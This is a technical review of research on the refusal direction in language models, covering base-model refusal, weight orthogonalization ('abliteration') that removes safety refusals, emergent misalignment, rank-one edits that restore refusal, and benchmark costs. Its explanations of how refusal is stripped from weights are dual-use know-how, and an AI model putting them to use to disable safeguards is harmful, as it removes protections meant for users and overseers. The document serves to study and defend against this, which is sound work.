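Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that base models often refuse harmful requests. On average, three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions, and both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The rates depend on how the prompt is written, because a base model has no chat template. Arditi and colleagues had assumed that base models do not refuse, and this explanation has so far treated refusal as something that safety training creates.

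In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction removed nearly all refusals, as it does in chat models. Adding a direction taken from the chat version made the base models refuse more. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

One possible source of that mechanism is ChatGPT's refusals, which may be in both models' pretraining text because the models appeared after ChatGPT's release. Commenters on the post added that developers may have filtered the text or included synthetic instructions. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text from before ChatGPT but still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and ablation did not work on it. In reply to a commenter, Kissane and colleagues reported that Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset,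 refused 13%.

A base model can therefore learn to refuse without text from ChatGPT, but ablation removed the refusals only in the two models that may have seen such text. We would expect this if repetitive refusals gather the behaviour into one direction. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison includes only one older model, LLaMA 1 7B. Kissane and colleagues point out that this model is also less capable and sometimes just repeats the instruction.

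Labunets's account is compatible with the base model already having a mechanism for refusal. The gradient pushes the activation towards the first word of a refusal, but how much each part of the network responds depends on its existing weights. If the base model already has some way of getting from a harmful request to "I cannot", strengthening it may be the easiest way to lower the loss.

Safety training seems to reuse the base model's refusal direction more in some models than in others. Du and colleagues took the refusal direction from each base model and ablated it in the corresponding chat model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, this lowered refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as ablating the chat model's own direction did. In Gemma 2 9B it lowered them only from 98% to 87%, and in Llama 3.1 8B from 98% to 95%, although ablating the chat models' own directions removed almost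 all refusals. Gemma's base direction has little effect in the chat model even though its chat direction works in the base model. So in Gemma and Llama, training did more than strengthen the direction found in the base model.

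## Does the edit reverse what safety training did to the weights?

Orthogonalization stops the refusals that safety training produces, but it doesn't reverse what that training did to the weights. It keeps every change from training that doesn't write along $\hat{r}$, and it also deletes what the base model's weights already wrote along $\hat{r}$.

### What the edit keeps and what it deletes

Let $W_0$ be a writer matrix in the base model and $W = W_0 + D$ the same matrix in the chat model. The change $D$ is the safety delta. Developers often release only a base model and a finished chat model, so in practice $D$ also includes changes from training the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

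Let $P = \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top$, which keeps only a vector's component along $\hat{r}$. (The earlier proof used $P$ for the opposite operation, deleting that component.) The edited matrix is

$$W' = (I - P)(W_0 + D)$$

and subtracting the base matrix gives

$$W' - W_0 = (I - P)D - PW_0$$

If the edit reversed training, this difference would be zero. The term $(I - P)D$ is everything training changed in the matrix except the part that writes along $\hat{r}$. The term $PW_0$ is what the base matrix wrote along $\hat{r}$, which the edit also deletes. The matrices that read from the residual stream keep all their changes from training.

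The columns of $(I - P)D$ are perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ and those of $PW_0$ lie along it, so the squared sizes of the two terms add up:

$$\|W' - W_0\|_F^2 = \|D\|_F^2 - \|PD\|_F^2 + \|PW_0\|_F^2$$

The edit therefore brings a matrix closer to its base version only if $D$ writes more along $\hat{r}$ than $W_0$ does. This is unlikely if $D$ is much smaller than $W_0$. Suppose $W_0$ has a Frobenius norm of 100, $D$ has a norm of 5, and the squared size of each is spread evenly across the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The edit then removes 0.006 from the squared distance of 25 and adds 2.4, so the distance rises from 5 to about 5.2. For the edit to bring the matrix closer, the share of $D$'s squared size along $\hat{r}$ would have to be more than 400 times $W_0$'s share.

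The matrix from the earlier worked example shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose it arose from this base matrix and this change:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 2.8 \\ 2.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the base matrix writes 2 along $\hat{r}$ for the input $(1, 0)$ and 2 for the input $(0, 1)$. Training raised the first amount to 3 and left the second at 2. The edit sets both to 0, whereas reversing that change would only lower the first to 2. For the input $(0, 1)$, training also added $(-0.8, 0.6)$ to the output, and the edit keeps this addition because it is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. The edit increases the matrix's distance from the base matrix from 1.41 to 3.

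The behaviour of edited models fits this account. If the edit had reversed training, it would have turned Llama 3 8B back into a base model, but the edited model still answered harmless instructions much as before. There is also some evidence that the deleted term $PW_0$ isn't negligible. In the base models that Arditi and colleagues examined, activations on harmful prompts already aligned with the refusal direction, so the base weights must have been writing along it. (Deleting $PW_0$ may also cost the model some of its abilities, which is a separate question.)

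Someone with both sets of weights could make a narrower edit, $W - PD$, which removes only what training added along $\hat{r}$ and leaves $PW_0$ in place. If this stopped refusals as well as orthogonalization does, refusal would depend on those additions. If it didn't, what the base weights write along $\hat{r}$ might already be enough to trigger refusal once later layers have learned to respond to it, or training might have made those weights write more along $\hat{r}$.

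### Training can change what old weights write

A matrix can write more along $\hat{r}$ after training even if $D$ has no component along it. Let $t$ be the input that a writer matrix receives in the base model and $t'$ the input it receives in the chat model for the same text. The amount that it writes along $\hat{r}$ changes by

$$\hat{r}^\top (W_0 + D)t' - \hat{r}^\top W_0 t = \hat{r}^\top D t' + \hat{r}^\top W_0 (t' - t)$$

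The first term on the right comes from the change to the matrix itself. The second comes from changes elsewhere in the network, which give the old weights a different input. In the example, the base matrix writes 2 along $\hat{r}$ for the input $(1, 0)$. If training elsewhere doubles that input, the matrix writes 4, even though its weights have not changed.

Orthogonalization blocks both routes, because $W'$ writes nothing along $\hat{r}$ for any input. Its success therefore doesn't reveal which route training used.

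Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied emergent misalignment rather than refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic begins to give harmful answers on unrelated ones. Nadaf blocked a set of directions first in the activations and then in the weight updates. To find these directions, Nadaf ran Qwen 2.5 14B on the same replies twice before any fine-tuning, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a subspace of a few dimensions.

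Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting this subspace from the residual stream. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas deleting a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. In a separate experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from the gradients of the writer matrices, so that the updates couldn't write along it. This left the share of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% with unmodified gradients.

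The equation above allows for this result. Here $P$ is the projection onto the whole subspace. Filtering the gradients makes $PD$ zero, but the old weights can still write along the subspace when their inputs change. In a further run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradients that wrote along the subspace, and 11.5% of answers were misaligned. Weight changes that write directly along the subspace can therefore produce some of the misaligned behaviour, but they aren't necessary for it.

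The comparison has a serious weakness, because fine-tuning changed seven kinds of matrix in the activation experiment but only the two kinds of writer matrix in the gradient experiment. Deleting the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, but was still 0.819 with filtered gradients. The activation filter may therefore have blocked much more than the spread to other topics.

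Emergent misalignment also seems to depend less on its subspace than refusal does on $\hat{r}$ in many chat models. When Nadaf deleted the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model, only 36.0% of the misalignment disappeared. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that blocking a direction in weight updates is equivalent to blocking it in activations, but it doesn't show how safety training installs refusal.

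### Measuring the change in activations

The difference between a base model's activations and its chat model's activations reflects the combined effect of both routes. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that this comparison is easy to get wrong, because researchers usually give the chat model its chat template and the base model plain text. The measured difference then also includes the effect of the template.

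Nakamura compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Giving both versions the same template reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the shifts from base to chat by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The main direction of the shifts still had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, because much of the shift was the same on harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

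Some of this agreement follows from the method. With $\mu$ and $\nu$ again standing for the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the average of the corrected shifts is

$$(\mu_{\text{chat}} - \nu_{\text{chat}}) - (\mu_{\text{base}} - \nu_{\text{base}})$$

The first bracket is the chat model's refusal direction before normalisation. If the base model did not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, the second bracket would be zero, and the average shift would match the refusal direction perfectly whatever training had done. The cosines are therefore not independent confirmation that training works along $\hat{r}$, and are more useful as a measure of how far training changed the base model's existing difference between the two kinds of prompt.

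Nakamura also tested whether the shifts affect behaviour. Deleting the three main directions of the template-matched shifts from the middle layers lowered refusals from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left refusals at 94% or more in all three models. These results are better evidence than the cosines that the shifts contribute to refusal, although in Llama the three directions in those layers account for only part of it.

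### How much of the safety delta lies along the refusal direction?

No one seems to have published this measurement, though it would not be hard to make. Given both sets of weights, a researcher could compute $\|PD\|_F^2 / \|D\|_F^2$ for each writer matrix and compare it with the same share for random directions and for $W_0$.

The closest figure comes from training that removes refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples and found that the weight update was 2.1 to 2.5 times as enriched along the refusal direction as along a random vector. If safety training were similar, almost all of $D$ would lie outside the refusal direction, and the edit would leave more than 99.8% of $D$ in the writer matrices, as measured by squared size. A random direction in a stream of 4,096 dimensions captures about 0.02% of a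 matrix's squared size. Even if the enrichment of 2.5 applies to plain size, and so becomes 6.25 when squared, the refusal direction's share would be only about 0.15%.

Even a small share of $D$ along $\hat{r}$ could matter a great deal, because what $D$ adds along $\hat{r}$ depends on its inputs as well as its size. Labunets's tiny training steps moved activations substantially along the refusal direction, but he did not measure how much of the weight updates lay along it.

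### Why weight changes can look unrelated and act alike

Researchers often compare two weight changes by their cosine, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. This can be misleading when the changes write along the same direction. For two rank-one changes with the output vector $\hat{r}$ and input vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(\hat{r}a^\top, \hat{r}b^\top) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(a\hat{r}^\top\hat{r}b^\top)}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \cos(a, b)$$

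Since $\hat{r}^\top\hat{r} = 1$, the shared output direction drops out, and only the input vectors affect the cosine. Take $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$:

$$\hat{r}a^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{r}b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices have a cosine of zero, but for the input $(1, 1)$ they both write $(0.6, 0.8)$. Changes with a high cosine can also have opposite effects on some inputs. The vectors $a = (10, 1)$ and $b = (10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but for the input $(0, 1)$ the change using $a$ writes $+\hat{r}$ and the change using $b$ writes $-\hat{r}$.

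Training can easily produce changes like the first pair. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix is a column vector, the gradient with respect to the matrix's output, times a row vector, the matrix's input. If repetitive refusals push the output in nearly the same direction, training on harmful medical requests and on harmful legal requests will give updates with similar columns. The rows will differ to the extent that the two kinds of request produce different activations inside the block.

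### Safety corrections in eight domains

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar such changes are in practice in *You Snooze, You Lose*. They worked with LoRA adapters. LoRA freezes a model's original matrix and trains only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is added to the original.

For each of eight domains, including medicine, law and chemistry, the researchers trained adapters on ordinary questions and answers. They then trained a second version of each adapter on the same data mixed with safety examples. The difference between the two versions is the domain's safety correction. Averaged over seven base models, attacks with harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time with the first version and 1.4% with the second.

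In Qwen 2.5 7B, the corrections for different domains had a mean cosine similarity of 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons exceeded 0.30 in absolute value. An adapter and its own safe version had a mean cosine similarity of 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single fixed correction to the weights can make every adapter safe.

They don't give a chance level, but it is easy to estimate. Two unrelated random matrices with $m$ rows and $n$ columns typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{mn}$ in absolute value, which is 0.0003 for a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix in this model. A mean of 0.028 is about 100 times as large, so the corrections are related, but only weakly.

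The initialization of the adapters makes the result harder to interpret. In standard LoRA training, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. If $A$ changes little during training, the adapter can respond only to a random set of 32 input directions out of 3,584. If two adapters with different random starts are trained toward exactly the same correction, each captures only the part within its own 32 directions, and the expected cosine between the results is about $32/3584$, or 0.009. This is lower than the 0.028 that Arazzi and colleagues measured between different domains.

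Arazzi and colleagues don't say whether all the adapters started from the same $A$. If they did, this problem would not arise, and 0.028 would be good evidence that the corrections really differ. Even if they didn't, the adapters were trained for many steps, so $A$ may have moved far enough from its starting value to reduce the problem.

The corrections probably also contain much besides safety. An adapter and its safe version learned from the same domain data, but the cosine between them was only 0.207. If the two are equally large, their difference is about 1.26 times the size of either. Some of that difference could come from random variation between training runs, which would pull the cosines between domains towards zero. Retraining an adapter from a new random start, without safety data, would show how much.

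Arazzi and colleagues also argue that the corrections differ in the weights but have a shared effect on activations. To test this, they computed a refusal direction from the base model and measured how far activations moved along it. Activations moved by 36.7 for harmful prompts, 17.1 for harmful prompts with their words in reverse order, and 6.1 for harmless questions from the domain.

But they measured this on different adapters, which came from a network they had trained to repair unsafe ones. These adapters may not affect activations the way ordinary safety training does. The same network repaired adapters from every domain, and one of its two components made them nearly identical, with a mean cosine of 0.909 between domains. The shared effect may therefore come from the repair network. Measuring the movement in the safety-trained adapters themselves would show whether it does.

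The network's other component gives better evidence that different weight changes can have similar effects. On average, its step was 0.23 times as long as the distance from an adapter to its safe version, and the cosine between this step and the true correction was 0.10, so it covered about 2% of the way to the safe adapter. Yet the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 66.9% to 18.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.0% to 11.9% in Gemma 2 9B.

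A simpler network moved adapters about as far, with a cosine of 0.07 with the true correction, but left the average rate in four models at 51.5%, compared with 25.3% for the better network. The better network's cosine was almost the same, so this measure is a poor guide to what a weight change will do.

### Looking for safety in the largest changes

Several researchers have looked for safety in small or low-rank parts of the weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies as forerunners. According to that paper, Jain and colleagues showed that fine-tuning changes the weights only minimally, in a way that clusters the activations of unsafe prompts, and Wei and colleagues intervened on individual neurons and low-rank parts of the weights.

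If safety training mainly changed the weights' output along a few directions, those might be the main output directions of $D$. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They found the main output directions of $D$ and fine-tuned the chat models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful replies. They then kept only the part of each new update that changed the output along those directions.

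Harmful updates lay along the main directions of $D$ no more than mathematical updates did, and neither kind lay along them more than along random directions. But harmful updates made the models more harmful, and mathematical updates improved their mathematics more, when restricted to the main directions than when restricted to random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any change along the main directions has a large effect, and that safety is not separate from general learning.

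Ponkshe and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that one direction controls most refusals. They chose directions by how much the weights changed along them, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose $\hat{r}$ by its effect on refusal. If only a small share of $D$ lies along $\hat{r}$, then $\hat{r}$ needn't be among the directions along which the weights changed most.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the overlap between the main output directions of safety updates and harmful updates, and it was never the highest among the pairs they compared. This test could also easily miss a single shared direction. The overlap score is divided by the number of dimensions in the smaller subspace, so if that subspace has 500 dimensions, one shared direction adds only 0.002. The study is good evidence against finding a safety direction by the size of the weight changes, but it provides little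 evidence about directions found from activations.

### A rank-one edit that strengthens refusal

If one rank-one edit can remove refusal without reversing training, another might strengthen refusal without repeating it. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested this with a method that they call rank-one safety injection. They compute a difference in means, as Arditi and colleagues did, and change each writer matrix to

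$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{r}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$.

An exact opposite of orthogonalization would use the input vector $W^\top\hat{r}$ and so amplify whatever the matrix already writes along $\hat{r}$. This edit uses $\bar{w}$ instead, so the amount it adds for an input $t$ is $\alpha\bar{w}^\top t$, which is $\alpha$ times the average entry of the matrix's original output. This amount can be negative, and the formula doesn't tie it to whether the request is harmful. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend the addition as a small push towards refusal for a typical input.

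The edit nevertheless raised the refusal rate on 550 harmful instructions in all nine chat models tested. Yi 6B went from 81.3% to 99.5% and Llama 3.2 1B from 79.5% to 92.7%. Most of the models already refused more than 89% of the instructions before the edit, so there was often little room to improve. There was more room on jailbreaks, and one set that succeeded against Qwen 2.5 7B 90.7% of the time before the edit succeeded 36.7% of the time after it.

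The models still answered most harmless instructions, although the share that Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered fell from 98.6% to 91.4% after the edit. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly changed by less than a few points. Abu Shairah and colleagues also report that the edit restored refusals in Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. Those models had therefore kept some of the mechanism that turns activity along $\hat{r}$ into a refusal.

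The edit uses neither $D$ nor the base model's weights, and the input vector for each matrix is a plain average of that matrix's rows. Its success suggests that a weight change can strengthen the same behaviour as training did without resembling the change training made, as long as it pushes activations along $\hat{r}$.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a version of Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on medical data. The researchers took a refusal direction from the model before the medical fine-tuning and added it to the attention and MLP writer matrices of a single layer in the fine-tuned model. The success score for adversarial suffixes fell from 31 to 4, but the score for another kind of attack rose from 1.4 to 2.8. A direction estimated before fine-tuning can therefore still control refusal afterwards,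 even if it works best at a different layer.

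## What else does the edit damage or change?

The weight edit affects every prompt, harmful or not. Once the writer matrices can't write along $\hat{r}$, the model also loses anything that component contributed to its answers about cooking or algebra. The damage depends on how much the model writes along $\hat{r}$ on ordinary prompts and how much later layers rely on that component.

### Where the cost comes from

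Suppose harmless activations have mean $\nu$, as before, and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary around that mean. Before the edit, the average square of an activation's component along $\hat{r}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{r}^\top x)^2\big] = (\hat{r}^\top \nu)^2 + \hat{r}^\top \Sigma\,\hat{r}$$

The term $(\hat{r}^\top \nu)^2$ comes from the mean harmless activation's component along $\hat{r}$, which is the same for every harmless prompt, and $\hat{r}^\top \Sigma\,\hat{r}$ comes from how much activations vary along $\hat{r}$ between harmless prompts.

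In an earlier example, the harmless mean was $(5, 0)$ and $\hat{r}$ was $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the mean had a component of 3 along $\hat{r}$. If two harmless prompts have components of 2 and 4, the average square is 10, of which 9 comes from the mean and 1 from the variation around it. The edit sets both components to zero, which moves the mean to $(3.2, -2.4)$. Adding back a constant 3, as the affine edit does, would restore the mean. But both prompts would then have a component of 3, so later layers could no longer use that component to tell them apart.

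According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a plain edit damages unrelated behaviour because $\hat{r}$ overlaps with the harmless mean. The standard edit in the earlier tables avoids this by first removing the overlap from $\hat{r}$. In the example, this leaves the direction $(0, 1)$, and ablating it doesn't move the harmless mean. However, it moves the harmful mean from $(8, 4)$ to $(8, 0)$, which is still 3 away from the harmless mean, whereas the plain edit makes the two means coincide. Protecting ordinary text in this way can therefore leave some of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

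The size of the deleted component only roughly predicts the damage, because deleting a large component has little effect if later layers don't use it. Researchers therefore measure the damage with benchmarks.

### Knowledge, reasoning and TruthfulQA in 2024

Arditi and colleagues ran four standard tests on their models before and after the edit. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three of the tests changed only slightly, by between −1.4 and +0.1 points on MMLU, −0.4 and +0.7 on ARC (school science questions), and −0.7 and +1.5 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). However, the tests did not use the chat template, the format in which the models normally hold conversations and refuse requests.

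All five models did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The drop ranged from 1.0 points in Llama 2 70B to 3.5 in Yi 34B.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. They also cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training also lowered its TruthfulQA scores. The drop therefore seems to come with losing refusal, whichever method removes it.

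The lower scores may arise because a model that has stopped declining requests is also less likely to reject a question's false premise. It is less likely that the models lost knowledge, since their MMLU scores held steady and the edited Llama 3 70B still explained that there is no irrefutable evidence for a flat Earth. If the first explanation is right, scores should fall more on conspiracy theories than on a subject like nutrition, where models rarely refuse.

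### Why did one model lose so much arithmetic?

A year later, Young (2025) compared several implementations of the edit in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* and found a much larger loss. One implementation tried many versions of the edit and kept one that balanced few refusals against little change in responses to harmless prompts. Two others made the edit in a single pass. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

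| Model | Unedited | Searched edit | Single pass, A | Single pass, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |

Yi 1.5 9B had the largest drop, losing 18.81 points under the searched edit, but it gained 1.51 under one of the single-pass edits. The searched edit lowered its scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by only about 1.5 points each.

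Young concludes that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to the edit. But each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so seven of the nine changes could easily be noise. The conclusion depends on Yi's result and, to a lesser extent, on DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 points.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematics may share some circuitry. If Yi's arithmetic depended on $\hat{r}$, however, the other two edits should have damaged it too. They may have removed less of $\hat{r}$, and an edit that barely changes a model will preserve its arithmetic even if the arithmetic depends on that direction. Young tabulates refusals and KL divergence together only for the searched edit.

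Small errors could also build up over a long calculation. Suppose a problem takes eight steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes at each step are independent. Yi's original score then corresponds to 95.8% accuracy per step, and its score after the edit to 92.2%, so a loss of under 4 points per step would be enough to explain the whole drop. In a multiple-choice test like MMLU, the model only has to choose among given answers, so the same disturbance would do less harm.

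The scoring may have contributed too. Young used strict answer matching, so a model that reached the right number but wrote it in a different format would have lost the point. Reading Yi's wrong answers would show how many were arithmetic mistakes.

### Results from 42 edited models

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports a broader test, covering 42 edited versions of ten models. Young averaged the change in score over five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K, IFEval (following instructions exactly), and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. The average change ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points.

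The 4.2-point loss came from a higher-rank edit to OLMo-2-32B that changed each matrix by up to rank 50. Ten of the 42 models had this kind of edit. Another ten had the plain difference-in-means edit, the only one in the study that made a strictly rank-one change to each matrix. The table shows the results for the ten difference-in-means models. It gives refusals as percentages of the same 972 harmful prompts and changes in score in percentage points.

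| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Mean change, five tests | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −5.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
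| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Most of these changes are within the noise, since each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points. The clearest exception is OLMo-2-32B, which lost 5.6 points on MBPP and 3.5 on IFEval.

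Many of these edits were also weak, so it isn't surprising that they did little damage. But the models that lost more refusals did not consistently lose more ability. Refusals fell by 45 points or more in three models, and two of those three scored slightly higher on average after the edit. Gemma-4-31B's average score fell by 1.2 points even though its refusals didn't fall at all.

Averaged over the ten models, the rank-one edit lowered scores by 0.4 points and the higher-rank edit by 1.2. The standard edit, which leaves the overlap with the harmless mean in place, lowered them by 0.3 points and left fewer refusals than the rank-one edit in every model. We would expect this if the overlap contributes to the damage but does little to produce refusals. However, this isn't a clean test, because the two edits differ in other ways and a 0.1-point difference is far too small to interpret.

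The largest losses were in programming, where the higher-rank edit to OLMo-2-32B lowered the MBPP score by 13.2 points and the four-direction edit to Gemma-4-31B lowered it by 8.4. GSM8K scores changed by between −0.8 and +1.2 points under the rank-one edit, and none of the 42 edits in the main set lowered them by more than 4.0, so these results don't support the idea that arithmetic is especially fragile. A special link between refusal and mathematics would not explain the programming losses, but accumulating errors could, because one wrong symbol can make a whole program fail.

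Differences between the two studies may explain some of their disagreement. The later one scored GSM8K with flexible matching, which is less strict about answer format. Its limit on changes to the first word of harmless replies would also have excluded the searched edit that badly damaged Yi.

### Does KL divergence predict the damage?

KL divergence compares the original model's next-token probabilities $P$ with the edited model's probabilities $Q$:

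$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-token probabilities is zero if the edit doesn't change them. If a model begins its replies with one of two words, and the edit moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. Researchers often measure it only for the first token of replies to harmless prompts, which is quick because the model doesn't have to write a whole answer.

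First-token divergence is a poor predictor of lost ability. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, its rank correlation with the change in benchmark scores was −0.03 across 56 edited models (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24). In the 2025 comparison, DeepSeek 7B had the lowest divergence, 0.043, but lost 4.47 points on GSM8K, while Mistral 7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost 0.15 points.

The correlation is near zero partly because the later study only accepted edits with a divergence of at most 0.1, and a real relationship could be hard to see in so narrow a range. Edits within that limit could still do serious damage. The post-norm correction that lowered Gemma-4-31B's score by 21.4 points had a divergence of only 0.061.

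A measure based on whole answers did better. For each answer $y$ that the original model gave to a harmless prompt, Young calculated how much less likely the edited model was to write the same tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{edited}}(y_t)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and each probability is conditional on the earlier tokens of the answer. This measure had a rank correlation of −0.48 (interval −0.66 to −0.24) with the change in benchmark scores, so models that had moved further from their original answers tended to lose more ability. A model can begin a solution with the same word as before and still go wrong in the middle, and only the longer measure can detect this.

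Even so, a correlation of −0.48 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The measure also counts some improvements as damage, because the original models mistakenly refused some harmless prompts, and an edited model that answers them scores as having moved away from the original.

More disturbance doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals. Across eight models in the 2025 comparison, Young found that those with higher first-token divergence tended to retain more refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation falls to about 0.3 without the two models whose divergence was above 1.6.

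One of those two, Qwen2.5-7B, still refused 42 of 100 harmful prompts at a divergence of 1.646. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the standard edit left 19 refusals out of 100 in the same model at a divergence of 0.074. The heavy disturbance in 2025 therefore came from that particular edit and was not needed to reduce refusals.

### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

The edit also reduces over-refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested the models on 350 harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Refusals of these prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the rank-one edit to Gemma-4-31B, which had not reduced refusals of harmful prompts either.

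This result suggests that mistaken refusals depend on much the same mechanism as correct ones. It fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. A user might welcome fewer mistaken refusals, but the edit has only made the model less likely to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, not better at recognizing it.

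### What a model reports about its own activations

An experiment on introspection shows that the refusal direction affects more than how a model responds to requests for help. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Another model judged whether the reply reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The researchers also ran trials with no injection to measure how often the model reported a thought that wasn't there.

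In Gemma 3 27B, ablating the refusal direction raised the rate at which the model detected injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%. The model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False reports also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. Results were similar in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers' explanation for the gain is that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts or inner states. If the refusal direction helps produce that denial, removing it should let the model report what it could already detect. Detection also rose substantially when they fine-tuned the original models on pairs of replies that favoured affirming inner states over denying them.

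A simple calculation supports this explanation. It assumes that the model has an internal signal that is higher on average after an injection, that the signal is normally distributed with the same spread in trials with and without an injection, and that the model answers "yes" when the signal is above some threshold. The rates after ablation then put the two averages 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the averages stay the same and the threshold rises until the model detects only 10.8% of injections, false reports fall to about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the 0% that the researchers observed. We would expect these figures if ablation lowered the model's threshold for answering "yes" without improving its ability to detect injections.

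Internal evidence supports the same conclusion. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to a circuit that still works after refusal ablation. The direction that best separates detected concepts from undetected ones is also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09). The refusal direction thus seems to carry a general tendency to decline or deny, both for dangerous requests and for questions about the model itself. This is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals of requests that treat the model as human share a component with other refusals.

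The edit doesn't always make self-reports more accurate. In experiments by Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B lost its ability to recognise its own replies after the edit. In the experiments on injected concepts, the ablated Gemma model became less coherent when concepts were injected more strongly, so the researchers compared the models at a lower strength.

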